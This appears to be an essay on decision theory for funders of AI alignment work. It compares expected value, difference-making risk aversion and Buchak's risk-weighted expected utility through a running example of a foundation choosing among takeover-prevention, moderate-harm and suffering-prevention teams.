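A little difference-making risk aversion is enough to turn a donor away from catastrophe work altogether. Someone who maximises expected value would give up a certain rescue of 10 people for any chance above 1% of saving 1,000. According to the model that Duffy built with Clatterbuck, a donor who insists on at least 3% should fund none of the four catastrophe projects. In a companion report, Rethink Priorities (2023) varied the odds across twelve hypothetical projects, counting only benefits to people over the next 120 to 180 years. Projects with a 45% chance of raising the risk, if they had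 any effect, became worse than doing nothing under slight difference-making risk aversion. Projects with a 90% chance of lowering it were still better than doing nothing under small to moderate aversion.

Duffy acknowledges the study's limits. Many of its inputs are guesses. It leaves out indirect effects and diminishing returns, so it applies only to small sums spent at one time. Its simple model of existential risk excludes s-risks, so the outcome column can't show how much a funder with outcome risk aversion should spend on preventing astronomical suffering. The change of sign under difference-making risk aversion is more trustworthy than any single score, because it requires only a small chance of success and some chance of doing harm.

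### The same reversal in the running example

The foundation's three teams show the same pattern. Let the risk function be r(p) = p², and apply it to the difference each team makes. Moderate-harm reduction has a 1.5% chance of turning a damaged future into a flourishing one, a gain of 40, and otherwise changes nothing. Suffering prevention has a 0.2% chance of a gain of 100. Their scores are:

- moderate-harm reduction: 0.015² × 40 = 0.009;
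- suffering prevention: 0.002² × 100 = 0.0004.

Takeover prevention takes more arithmetic because it can do harm. There is about one chance in 9,000 that the team saves humanity from extinction and astronomical suffering follows, a loss of 100. The calculation starts from that worst case and adds each improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well:

−100 + (0.99989² × 100) + (0.00989² × 60) + (0.00556² × 40) ≈ −0.015

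The takeover-prevention team has the highest expected value (0.80, against 0.60 for moderate-harm reduction and 0.20 for suffering prevention), but it now looks worse than doing nothing. This is because squaring roughly doubles the weight of a small chance of harm and reduces the weight of a small chance of good to almost nothing. If the foundation instead applies the same function to the state of the world, takeover prevention still ranks first.

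An exponent of 2 reflects strong risk aversion, though. A donor with that exponent would need a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people to give up saving 10 for certain. A donor who would accept a chance of about 5% has an exponent of roughly 1.5. At that exponent, takeover prevention scores 0.059, which is worse than moderate-harm reduction at 0.073 but better than doing nothing.

The result also depends on what counts as a difference. The calculation gives the takeover team credit only in worlds where its work changes the outcome. If the foundation instead counts a lower probability of extinction as an achievement in itself, every team is certain to make a difference, because the example stipulates how many points each team moves. The teams are then ranked by expected value again. In reality nobody knows how many points a team would move, and a cautious funder could still object to that uncertainty.

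### The argument from stochastic dominance

Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion is inconsistent with pure benevolence, which they understand as preferring whatever makes the world better. They start with a coin toss. In this version of their case, the numbers show how good the world would be:

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
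| Option B | 10 | 22 |

Choosing A adds 10 however the coin lands, while choosing B adds nothing on heads and 22 on tails. With the squared risk function, the difference made by A scores 10 and that made by B scores 0.25 × 22 = 5.5, so a donor with this attitude picks A.

But A leaves the world at 10 or 20 with equal chances, while B leaves it at 10 or 22 with equal chances. B therefore stochastically dominates A, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a better chance of reaching some, here those above 20 and up to 22. It's hard to see why someone who cared only about how the world turns out would choose A. The same problem arises for any degree of difference-making risk aversion, though if the aversion is milder, the example may need a bonus smaller than 2 on option B.

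This is a convincing objection to the attitude as a general rule, but it doesn't settle the foundation's choice, because no team's work dominates another's in the running example. Suffering prevention gives the best chance of avoiding astronomical suffering, takeover prevention gives the best chance of an outcome no worse than a damaged future, and moderate-harm reduction gives the best chance of a flourishing future.

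Dominance may be more common once we account for value in the rest of the world. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, shows that, under certain conditions, enough uncertainty about value from other sources makes stochastic dominance favor many of the same choices as expected value. Buchak accepts that in such cases even a risk-averse donor should choose the option with the higher expected value. The result could apply to the foundation, because ten million pounds is a small addition to a world whose total value is very uncertain. However, it requires that uncertainty to be independent of the grant's effects. This condition fails if a donor is unsure how much the suffering of digital minds matters, because that affects both the value of the world and the value of s-risk work.

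### The argument from collective defeat

The other objection is that when many donors share the attitude, their combined choices can make the outcome certain to be worse. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors who can each choose a safe project or a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does some small harm. The risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both donors choose it, exactly one will succeed, so together they would save four lives and do no harm. But each donor worries about being the one who saves nobody, so both choose the safe project, and together they save the same four lives but also do harm.

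In a larger example, closer to real philanthropy, 1,000 donors each choose between a sure gain of 1 and an independent 1% chance of a gain of 150. The gamble has an expected value of 1.5, but its value under the squared risk function is only 0.0001 × 150 = 0.015. Every donor therefore takes the sure gain, for a total of 1,000. If they had all gambled, the expected total would have been 1,500, and they would have had about an 87% chance of getting the seven or more successes needed to beat 1,000.

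A single donor who made all 1,000 choices would take the gambles even if equally risk-averse. Applying the squared function to the total gives the gambles a value of more than 1,200. The separate donors do worse because each considers only a small part of what they achieve together.

The example assumes the gambles are independent. If every donor had bet on the same event, the total would be zero 99% of the time, and the single cautious donor would take the sure 1,000 instead. Alignment research probably falls between these two cases. Ten teams with different ideas for preventing takeover can fail for separate reasons, but they may all fail if someone builds powerful AI in a way none of them planned for.

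Well-meaning people can also end up with a bad result for ordinary reasons, as when two friends who want to have lunch together go to different restaurants because each guessed wrongly about the other. Greaves and colleagues reply that a phone call would solve the friends' problem, whereas the two donors could know everything about each other's plans and still choose the safe option, because their problem lies in what they want.

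They admit that this argument isn't conclusive. In one of their own examples, two people who care only about the state of the world, but have different degrees of outcome risk aversion, can also end up with a result that is certainly worse than one they could have had, so collective defeat isn't peculiar to difference-making. The dominance argument is cleaner because it needs only one person. But collective defeat also extends to donors who are averse to ambiguity about the difference they make, and those donors need not violate stochastic dominance.

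### Can difference-making be defended?

Clatterbuck gives a practical defence of focusing on the difference a grant makes. A donor can make an educated guess about that difference but has almost no idea how much value the world contains in total, so focusing on the difference may be a sensible working method for someone who ultimately wants the best world. The method fails in the coin case because B helps exactly when the world would otherwise be worse. A donor could watch for that pattern and use the method only where it is absent.

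Judging a grant only by its own effect leaves out the background situation, which a risk-averse funder needs to know. Someone who owes a violent bookmaker $1,000 should bet cautiously with $950 in hand, but may need a long shot with only $100. A funder who thinks humanity is probably heading for disaster is in a similar position to the bettor with $100. Clatterbuck acknowledges that it is unclear whether judging a grant only by its own effect works better than the alternatives.

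Another defence is that making a difference matters in itself. Greaves and colleagues suspect that the attitude comes from a wish for a meaningful life, and they find it incoherent to seek meaning through benevolence while acting against what benevolence recommends. Clatterbuck replies that the concern need not be about oneself. It would be tragic if humanity spent all its resources on preventing an AI catastrophe that was never going to happen, no matter who paid for it. People also tend to give more credit for good results than for good attempts, and many think a life that steadily improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same total happiness.

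These common intuitions give the foundation little reason to judge each grant by its own chance of success. The case of humanity's wasted resources is about what everyone achieves together, so a foundation that takes it seriously should ask whether alignment research as a whole will make a difference. In the example of the 1,000 donors, that is a reason to take the gamble. It may be fair to praise people more when their work succeeds, but who gets the credit makes no difference to the people a grant might save.

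St. Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, has some sympathy with the attitude and tries to repair it. One problem is that the usual version treats doing nothing as special. Almost any action could have bad side effects, and so could inaction, but the donor gives extra weight to harms from acting. Taken far enough, this discourages any action. It can even count against persuading another funder to take fewer risks, because that funder's gamble might have paid off.

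One repair is to give less than proportional weight to both large gains and large losses. The donor then no longer treats a remote chance of doing harm as a decisive reason not to act, but still values long shots at less than their expected value.

Another fix is to sort the possible results from worst to best before comparing them. In the coin case, doing nothing gives 0 or 10, option A gives 10 or 20, and option B gives 10 or 22. After sorting, A adds 10 to both results, while B adds 10 to the worse one and 12 to the better one. B now ranks above A, which removes the conflict with stochastic dominance. But the donor is no longer asking what the grant would change in each possible world, which was much of the attitude's appeal. Sorting also does little for takeover prevention in the running example, raising its score only from −0.015 to −0.011, because the small chance of extra astronomical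 suffering remains.

St. Jules also suggests treating each option in turn as the baseline, instead of always using inaction. The choice between two grants can then depend on whether a third is available, which many people find irrational. This approach can also lead a risk-averse donor to take more risk. For example, a donor might have to choose between saving one life for certain and a one in a million chance of saving a million. With the gamble as the baseline, the safe option carries a tiny risk of saving almost a million fewer lives, and a risk-averse donor gives that loss so much weight that they choose the gamble.

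## Ranking agendas by expected value

A funder who cares about the state of the world, and is neutral about risk, ranks the three teams by expected value. Each team's gain is the probability it moves multiplied by the utility gap it moves that probability across:

- takeover prevention: 0.01 × 80.4 = 0.80;
- moderate-harm reduction: 0.015 × 40 = 0.60;
- suffering prevention: 0.002 × 100 = 0.20.

The 80.4 is the average utility of the futures in which humanity survives. Without any new work, the forecast has an expected value of 72.4, and even the best grant would raise that by only about 1%. A strict expected-value maximiser would give all ten million pounds to the takeover team, unless the last few million would do more good elsewhere.

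### How the ranking changes with values

The utility of astronomical suffering affects this ranking more than any other number does. In the table, that utility falls step by step while everything else stays the same.

| Utility of astronomical suffering | Takeover prevention | Moderate-harm reduction | Suffering prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| −300 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
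| −386 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| −1,000 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| −1,940 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.88 |
| −7,340 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 14.68 |

Suffering prevention ranks first once astronomical suffering is valued at about −386, nearly four times as bad as flourishing is good. Risk-neutral funders can compare their own values with this threshold by imagining a choice between certain extinction and a gamble between flourishing and astronomical suffering. Those who would take the gamble only if the chance of flourishing were above 79% should fund suffering prevention. Thoughtful people differ on whether they would require more than that. Takeover prevention starts to do harm at −7,340, which corresponds to requiring an almost 99% chance of flourishing.

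This disagreement is about values, so no forecast about AI can settle it. Population ethics makes it harder to resolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises the possibility that we have a duty not to create bad lives but no duty to create good ones, and the question of what to do when nobody knows whether a future life will be good or bad. A funder who accepts this asymmetry will give less weight than the example does to the happy future generations that survival makes possible.

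Reducing moderate harms can also rank first. It does more good than preventing takeover if the damaged future is worth less than about 49, instead of 60, or if the takeover team lowers the risk by less than three-quarters of a percentage point. For example, if the baseline extinction risk is 3% and the team removes a tenth of it, the team's gain is only 0.24.

### Arguments for neutrality about risk

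The traditional justification for multiplying and adding in this way is the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to what decision theorists call independence. Under this principle, if two options lead to the same result when some event happens, that event should make no difference to a funder's choice between them.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a treaty will secure a flourishing future whatever the foundation does. If the treaty fails, a cautious policy leads to the damaged future, while a bold policy gives a 75% chance of flourishing and a 25% chance of extinction. A funder with the squared risk function from the last section scores the policies as follows:

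- once the treaty has failed, the cautious policy scores 60 and the bold one 0.75² × 100 = 56;
- while the treaty is undecided, the cautious policy scores 60 + 0.5² × 40 = 70 and the bold one 0.875² × 100 = 77.

So this funder backs the bold policy today but will want to abandon it if the treaty fails, even though the funder knew that the choice matters only in that case. Someone who maximises expected value prefers the bold policy today and still prefers it if the treaty fails.

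A defender of risk aversion can reply that the two situations differ, because the bold policy carries a 25% risk of extinction in one and 12.5% in the other. Someone who cares about the whole spread of outcomes may reasonably accept the smaller risk and refuse the larger. The sure-thing principle rules out this concern from the start, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who shares that concern. Still, planning to do something you expect to regret is a real drawback, and it will affect a foundation that makes commitments years ahead.

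On another view, people may be cautious with their own lives but not with other people's. In *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason…*, Snowden (2015) takes Buchak's challenge to the sure-thing principle seriously but argues that risk aversion is unjustified when preferences are altruistic. In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) draws the same line between choices for oneself and for others, and concludes that a donor should maximise expected welfare.

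The two-button case shows the appeal of ranking by expected value. Suppose 1,200 people are in danger, and the safe button would save ten of them chosen at random. Each person then has a 0.83% chance of rescue from the safe button and a 1% chance from the gamble. All 1,200 should want the donor to gamble, because pressing the safe button would lower everyone's chance of rescue.

The argument is much weaker when the options help different people, as alignment agendas often do. A user whom a chatbot misleads next year has nothing to gain from the survival of people born in the year 3000. The argument also leaves out concerns about the world as a whole. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, imagines that a black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years and that humanity has the resources to build only one of two starships. Each ship would work under only one of two equally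 likely physical theories. Under the first theory, the universe contains millions of other civilisations, and under the second, humanity is almost certainly alone. The choice of ship affects neither any individual's prospects nor the expected number of lives. Yet it seems reasonable to build the ship that works if humanity is alone, because the other choice risks leaving a universe with nobody in it. Many people who worry about extinction have this kind of concern, and altruism doesn't seem to rule it out.

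### The long run

A more practical argument is that risk aversion makes little difference over a lifetime of decisions. Good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many independent gambles, so the average result gets close to the expected value. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse people would therefore want to take the option with the highest expected value every time. The argument also assumes that each decision should follow the plan that is best for the whole series, a premise often called resolute choice.

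Wilkinson proves in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that the argument is partly right. If one option has a higher expected value than another, most risk-averse rules will rank it higher once enough other risky decisions accompany it, even if those decisions are not alike. But the number needed can be very large. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. A donor who values the square root of the number of people cured prefers the certain cure until the choice comes up more than 2,540 times. For a donor with a logarithmic scale, the threshold is about 5,060.

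For the squared risk function, Wilkinson gives a figure of only 11 repetitions, which appears to be a slip. Eleven tries still leave a 90% chance of curing nobody, and they score about 1.1, compared with 11 for the sure gain. The gamble scores higher only after roughly 320,000 repetitions, which makes Wilkinson's case stronger. Fewer repetitions are needed when the gamble has a bigger advantage. About 270 are enough in the earlier example of the 1,000 donors, where the gamble was worth 1.5 times as much as the sure gain.

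Some disagreements between risk-averse choices and expected value persist even over a long series of decisions. When two options have equal expected value, a risk-averse person may still prefer one, however often the choice recurs. A donor whose willingness to take a bet doesn't depend on how earlier bets turned out will also keep disagreeing with expected value. However many decisions follow, a moderately risk-averse person will refuse a gamble if the stakes are high enough. And if people decide each case based on what they will actually choose later, instead of following a plan, risk aversion returns near the end of the series. Wilkinson's example is an elderly philanthropist writing a will.

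Alignment funders may be in a similar position to that philanthropist. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. The dates range from 2027 to 2047, and the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus is 2032. A foundation that makes one large grant a year would have between one and twenty tries, far fewer than 270.

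The payoffs also don't add up across bets as the long-run argument requires. Curing a second person of blindness is as good as curing the first, but nobody can save humanity from the same takeover twice, and a single failure may end the series of bets. Small bets elsewhere in the foundation's portfolio can't average out a stake of that size. The long-run argument therefore gives risk neutrality the least support in work on preventing takeover, where risk neutrality matters most. It works much better for moderate harms, where a funder can back dozens of fixes for separate faults in separate products and add up the successes.

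### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney's argument from uncertainty about the rest of the world, discussed in the last section, does not depend on the funder making a series of bets. Its main premise is that a funder should never choose a stochastically dominated option. The uncertainty is about value the funder cannot affect, such as the welfare of everyone who has already lived.

Suppose a safe grant adds s to the value of the world, and a long shot adds V with probability p. Pick any level of total value, t. The safe grant lifts the world past t only if the total would otherwise have fallen short by less than s. If g(t) is the probability density of the total around t, then:

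- the safe grant raises the chance of reaching t by about s × g(t);
- the long shot raises it by about p × V × g(t).

When pV is greater than s, the long shot has a better chance of reaching any given level of value, so it dominates. Even a very risk-averse funder should choose it.

The approximation works only if the density barely changes over a distance of V. The background uncertainty must therefore be wide compared with the stakes and have heavy tails, meaning the probability of extreme totals falls off slowly. It must also be independent of what the grant does. Tarsney also assumes that the value of the world is the sum of the value of individual lives, counted impartially.

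If V is astronomical, the long shot can't raise the chance of reaching any level by more than p. Tarsney shows that p then has to exceed roughly s divided by the spread of the background, which is the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles. At $3,500 a life, the price Tarsney quotes for the best public-health charities, a donor with ten million dollars can save about 2,900 people with the safe grant. If the spread is a billion lives, the long shot needs about three chances in a million. Tarsney cites an estimate that $100 billion could cut extinction risk by one percentage point. At a constant rate, this donor's money would cut it by one in a million, which is too little for a spread of a billion lives but enough for a spread of ten billion. If only one surviving future in a hundred turns out to be vast, the spread has to be about 300 billion lives.

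Tarsney thinks the real spread is probably wide enough, mainly because nobody knows how well or badly the enormous number of animals in Earth's history have lived. That's plausible for a donor choosing between vitamin supplements and work against extinction. It's less plausible for the foundation, because all three of its teams try to change the whole human future. The background would have to be uncertain on that scale, and Earth has had too few past inhabitants for that. Uncertainty about distant alien civilisations might be wide enough, but few funders will want to use it to choose between takeover prevention and suffering prevention.

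### Fanaticism

The main objection to maximising expected value is that it implies fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any modest good that is certain. This implication holds if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be.

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) quotes a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimates that an interstellar civilisation could support at least 10^52 digital lives. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, Bostrom concludes, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth vastly more than a billion lives. With stakes this high, perhaps everyone should wear protective equipment to work in case they are carrying a new pathogen that could end humanity.

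This objection applies to the chance that one grant averts an AI catastrophe, which is tiny, perhaps one in a million for ten million dollars if the estimate above is right. People often apply it instead to the chance of the catastrophe itself, which many experts don't consider tiny. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey put it at 5%. Similarly, one vote is very unlikely to decide an election, even if a candidate has an even chance of winning. This is easy to miss in the running example, where each team changes the chance of catastrophe by a sizable fraction of a percentage point. If every effect were 10,000 times smaller, the teams would keep their order, but their advantage over a reliable project outside alignment could disappear.

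The distinction also affects the remedies. One proposal is to ignore the best and worst possibilities, say the most extreme 0.01% at each end. Work on extinction would be unaffected, because lowering the risk from 5% to 4.9999% changes outcomes well within the range that still counts. But the proposal could rule out work on s-risks for a funder who puts the probability of astronomical suffering at 0.001%.

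To avoid fanaticism altogether, a funder would always have to prefer a large enough sure improvement to a small enough *shift* in probability, whatever the outcomes. Tarsney shows that this leads to circular preferences. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and the funder always prefers improving every future by one notch to moving 1% of probability from a bad outcome to a far better one. The funder will accept a drop of 100 notches in the first future in exchange for a one-notch improvement in every future, then the same deal for the second, and so on. After 100 deals, every future has gained 100 notches and lost 100, so the funder is back at the start despite having preferred each step to the one before. A funder who rejects fanaticism must therefore accept circular preferences, deny that a guaranteed better outcome is preferable to a guaranteed worse one, or hold that some outcomes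 can't be improved or made worse.

Even choosing between a sure thing and a long shot is difficult. Suppose you would always give up 1% of your current chance of success for a large enough increase in the prize. About 1,375 such trades take you from certainty to a one-in-a-million chance. To avoid preferring that long shot, you must refuse one of the trades or deny that preferences carry over from step to step. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks it better to accept fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough prize is better than a sure thing. Rejecting it has other problems, including judgements that depend on remote events nobody can affect. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that some of these arguments defeat only the less plausible moderate views, while others apply equally to fanaticism.

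Full fanaticism also has problems. The prizes in a coin-tossing game can grow so fast that a fanatic would prefer playing to any prize on offer. The fanatic would therefore swap any winnings for another play, and Tarsney shows how a series of such swaps leads to a result worse than one the fanatic could have had. In a 2026 book, Tarsney concludes that reason permits a wide range of attitudes to long shots and rules out only the extremes. This seems about right, and it means that a funder can turn down a one-in-a-googol gamble without having a reason to dismiss one-in-a-million effects on a 5% risk.

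The more useful safeguard may be to check the assumptions behind the largest estimates of value. Estimates of astronomical value usually depend on the "time of perils" hypothesis that extinction risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next century or so. Defenders say that even a 1% credence in this hypothesis makes the stakes enormous. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, calls this argument the "nontrivial probability gambit" and objects that defenders assign the credence without offering substantial new evidence. A funder can accept this objection and still maximise expected value.

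### Caution from diminishing value

Expected-value reasoning can also be extremely cautious. Growiec and Prettner ask when a planner acting for all of humanity should allow transformative AI. The planner gives no extra weight to bad outcomes, but each increase in consumption matters less than the last. If C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence, the utility of a year is:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

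The curvature θ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Utility has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1) when θ is above 1 (for example, 2 when θ is 1.5) and no ceiling when θ is 1 or less.

Without transformative AI, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, either growth jumps to 30% or everyone dies at once and utility falls to zero. At a utility curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner should go ahead only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. At a curvature of 1, the limit is 45%. At 2, it is about 0.001%, and at 0.7 the planner accepts any risk short of certain death.

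The 0.28% looks less strange given how little the planner has to gain. The published results imply that people today already consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which gives them 99.5% of the highest utility possible at a curvature of 1.5. Unlimited wealth could add only the remaining 0.5%. If today's consumption were only 50 times subsistence, the same formula would allow a risk of about 9%. Growiec and Prettner advise caution because their curvature comes largely from studies of individuals, and because the same number has to describe both how people spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

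They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Even at a curvature of 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. However, they can't use the model to rank suffering prevention, because it includes no outcome worse than death.

Diminishing value can also change the ranking of the foundation's teams. Suppose the damaged future is mostly a poorer version of the flourishing one, and extra wealth matters so little that the damaged future has a utility of 90 instead of 60. Takeover prevention then rises from 0.80 to 0.93, because the futures it saves are better, while moderate-harm reduction falls from 0.60 to 0.15, behind suffering prevention at 0.20. If the damage is oppression or misery rather than lost income, the diminishing value of wealth is no reason to raise the utility above 60.

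## Ranking agendas by risk-weighted expected utility

A funder can accept every probability and utility in the running example and still object to ranking agendas by their average utility, weighted by probability. In such an average, a slightly better chance of flourishing can make up for a slightly worse chance of catastrophe. Lara Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), lets the funder give the worse possibilities more weight than the average does.

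### How the rule works

Buchak explains the rule with a trip to the beach. There is a 20% chance of cold weather (utility 2), a 40% chance of warm weather (3) and a 40% chance of hot weather (6). The expected value is:

(0.2 × 2) + (0.4 × 3) + (0.4 × 6) = 4

The same total comes from starting at the worst outcome and working upwards. The trip is certain to give at least 2. There is an 80% chance that the weather is at least warm, which adds 1, and a 40% chance that it is hot, which adds another 3:

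2 + (0.8 × 1) + (0.4 × 3) = 4

REU changes only the probabilities in this second sum, by putting each through the risk function r. If r(p) = p², then 80% becomes 64% and 40% becomes 16%:

2 + (0.64 × 1) + (0.16 × 3) = 3.12

This person would swap the trip for anything certain to be worth more than 3.12. In general, order the utilities from worst (u₁) to best (uₙ), and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting uᵢ or better. Then:

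REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The risk function must give 0 for a probability of 0 and 1 for a probability of 1, and it must never fall as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the expected value. If r(p) = p^k with k above 1, an unlikely benefit gets less weight than its probability. If k is below 1, it gets more, so the chooser is risk-seeking.

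The same formula works when the worst outcome is negative, and the sum then starts below zero. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of a coin toss that either loses 100 or wins 200. Its expected value is −100 + (0.5 × 300) = 50, but squaring the probability of winning lowers its score to −100 + (0.25 × 300) = −25, so a person with that attitude to risk should refuse the bet.

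### The foundation's three teams

If the foundation funds nobody, it has a 99% chance of avoiding astronomical suffering, an 89% chance of at least a damaged future and a 50% chance of a flourishing one. With the squared function, that forecast scores:

−100 + (0.99² × 100) + (0.89² × 60) + (0.5² × 40) = 55.54

Funding the takeover team changes all three probabilities:

−100 + (0.98989² × 100) + (0.89989² × 60) + (0.50556² × 40) = 56.80

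The gain is 1.26. The same calculation for the other teams and for other exponents gives these gains:

| Risk function | Takeover prevention | Moderate-harm reduction | Suffering prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (expected value) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| p^1.5 | 1.06 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| p² | 1.26 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| p³ | 1.56 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

Takeover prevention stays first and its lead grows. The other two teams change places at an exponent of about 2.6.

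To see why, look at how much a small change in probability counts at each step up from the worst outcome. That depends on how steep the risk function is at the probability of getting at least that far:

| Step up | Chance of getting at least that far | Weight with p² | Weight with p³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From astronomical suffering to extinction | 99% | 1.98 | 2.94 |
| From extinction to the damaged future | 89% | 1.78 | 2.38 |
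| From the damaged future to flourishing | 50% | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Under expected value, all these weights are 1. Suffering prevention affects only the first step, where the weight grows fastest. Moderate-harm reduction affects only the last step, where squaring leaves the weight at 1 and cubing lowers it to 0.75. Takeover prevention gets most of its value from the middle step.

Suffering prevention also overtakes takeover prevention, but only at an exponent of about 11. A donor with that exponent would rather save one person for certain than take an even chance of saving 1,000. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so the utility a funder assigns to astronomical suffering matters more than the exact degree of risk aversion. By expected value, suffering prevention ranks first once that utility falls below about −386. The threshold is about −307 with the squared function and −256 with the cubed one.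 A funder who sets the utility at −300 would therefore choose the takeover team by expected value and the suffering team with the cubed function.

Such a funder should check where the −300 came from. If it reflects a judgement about how bad the suffering would be, the funder can legitimately apply a risk function as well. But if the funder lowered the number from −100 only to be safe, applying the risk function counts the same caution twice.

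### Insurance, steady gains and lottery tickets

Buchak's three programmes with equal expected value help predict such results without the arithmetic. Insurance makes a terrible event less likely, a steady programme adds a little good if nothing dramatic happens, and a lottery ticket makes a wonderful event more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the terrible event (−100) and the wonderful one (100) each have a 10% chance. All three programmes raise expected value by 1. With the squared function, insurance raises risk-weighted expected utility by 1.81, the steady programme by 1.00 and the lottery ticket by 0.21.

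The order doesn't depend on squaring, or even on REU. Buchak points out that all three options have the same average result, but the steady programme spreads the possible results further apart than the insurance does, and the lottery ticket spreads them further still. Anyone who dislikes a wider spread around the same average will rank them in this order.

One odd exception is that an extremely risk-averse person may prefer the steady programme to insurance if the programme adds one unit in every case, even when the terrible event happens. This version raises the worst possible result to −99, whereas insurance leaves it at −100. Buchak gives the reasoning as "at least we'll all be healthier!" if a nuclear war kills us. With the invented figures, this preference requires an exponent above about 37.

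Suffering prevention is the purest insurance of the foundation's three options. Takeover prevention is also mainly insurance, because it reduces the risk of extinction, the second-worst outcome, but it slightly raises the risk of the worst one. It is also partly a lottery ticket, because more than half of the probability it takes away from extinction goes to flourishing.

Moderate-harm reduction is harder to classify. In the example it raises the chance of the best outcome, as a lottery ticket does, although it sounds like the steady programme and its supporters often value it for being dependable. It avoids the usual penalty under the squared function only because flourishing is already as likely as not. If flourishing had started at 10%, the same 1.5-point increase would have gained only about 0.13.

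Suppose the team's work instead makes a damaged future less damaged, raising its utility from 60 to about 61.5, which adds the same expected value as before. The gain is 0.83 with the squared function and 0.89 with the cubed one, so the team still ranks above suffering prevention in both cases. A risk-averse funder should therefore ask a team that works on slanted advice whether it expects to turn a bad future into a good one or only make it less bad.

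### The Allais case

The best-known argument for allowing such attitudes comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with four possible prize schemes:

| Scheme | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

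Most people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. Most also prefer D to C, because they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. No set of utilities fits both preferences. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of a, and $5 million a utility of b. Then:

- preferring A to B requires a > 0.89a + 0.1b, so 0.11a > 0.1b;
- preferring D to C requires 0.1b > 0.11a.

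REU can accommodate both. With a = 1, b = 2 and the squared function, A scores 1 and B scores 0.9901, while D scores 0.02 and C scores 0.0121. The rankings stay the same if we replace the prizes with extinction, the damaged future and the flourishing future, using the utilities from the running example.

Critics object that these preferences violate independence, and with it the sure-thing principle. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C is letting the payoff from those tickets change their preference, even though neither choice can affect that payoff.

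The defence is that the column affects how much ticket 1 matters, because ticket 1 is the only way to end up with nothing in B but one of 90 ways in D. In REU, an outcome's weight depends on its place among all the others, so the theory has to reject the full sure-thing principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, REU keeps a restricted version, which applies when the order of events from worst to best is the same for every option. The Allais preferences can't prove the full principle wrong, though, since people sometimes have irrational preferences.

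*Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, mentions redescribing the outcomes as another way out. Losing with ticket 1 in B means having given up a certain million, so perhaps the outcome is "nothing, plus regret". Expected value can then allow both preferences. But if people can relabel outcomes freely, the theory may not rule out any preferences. Regret is also less relevant to the foundation than to a gambler, because extinction would leave nobody to feel it.

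A theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a further reason not to explain all caution by the shape of the utility function. If someone who maximises expected utility would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all, which is absurd. Someone who values every dollar equally and uses the squared function would also refuse the small bet, but would accept the large one if the prize were more than $3,000.

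The Allais case is weaker support for REU than it looks, because a prize doesn't settle how a whole life goes. A person who wins a million dollars may still fall ill, and one who wins nothing may still be happy, so the rule has to cover those uncertainties too. When critics model each prize as a bell curve of possible lives, the rule produces the usual preferences only if the curves are so narrow that a new millionaire has less than one chance in 10²³ of a life no better than the one they expected without the money. Defenders can reply that the case is a thought experiment in which only the prizes matter. That may save the principle, but it gives people less reason to use the rule in real decisions.

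The foundation is better placed than the gambler because its four outcomes are supposed to describe whole futures. But each outcome covers a wide range of futures, and some damaged futures may be better than some flourishing ones. The more the outcomes overlap in value, the closer the REU ranking should be to the ranking by expected value.

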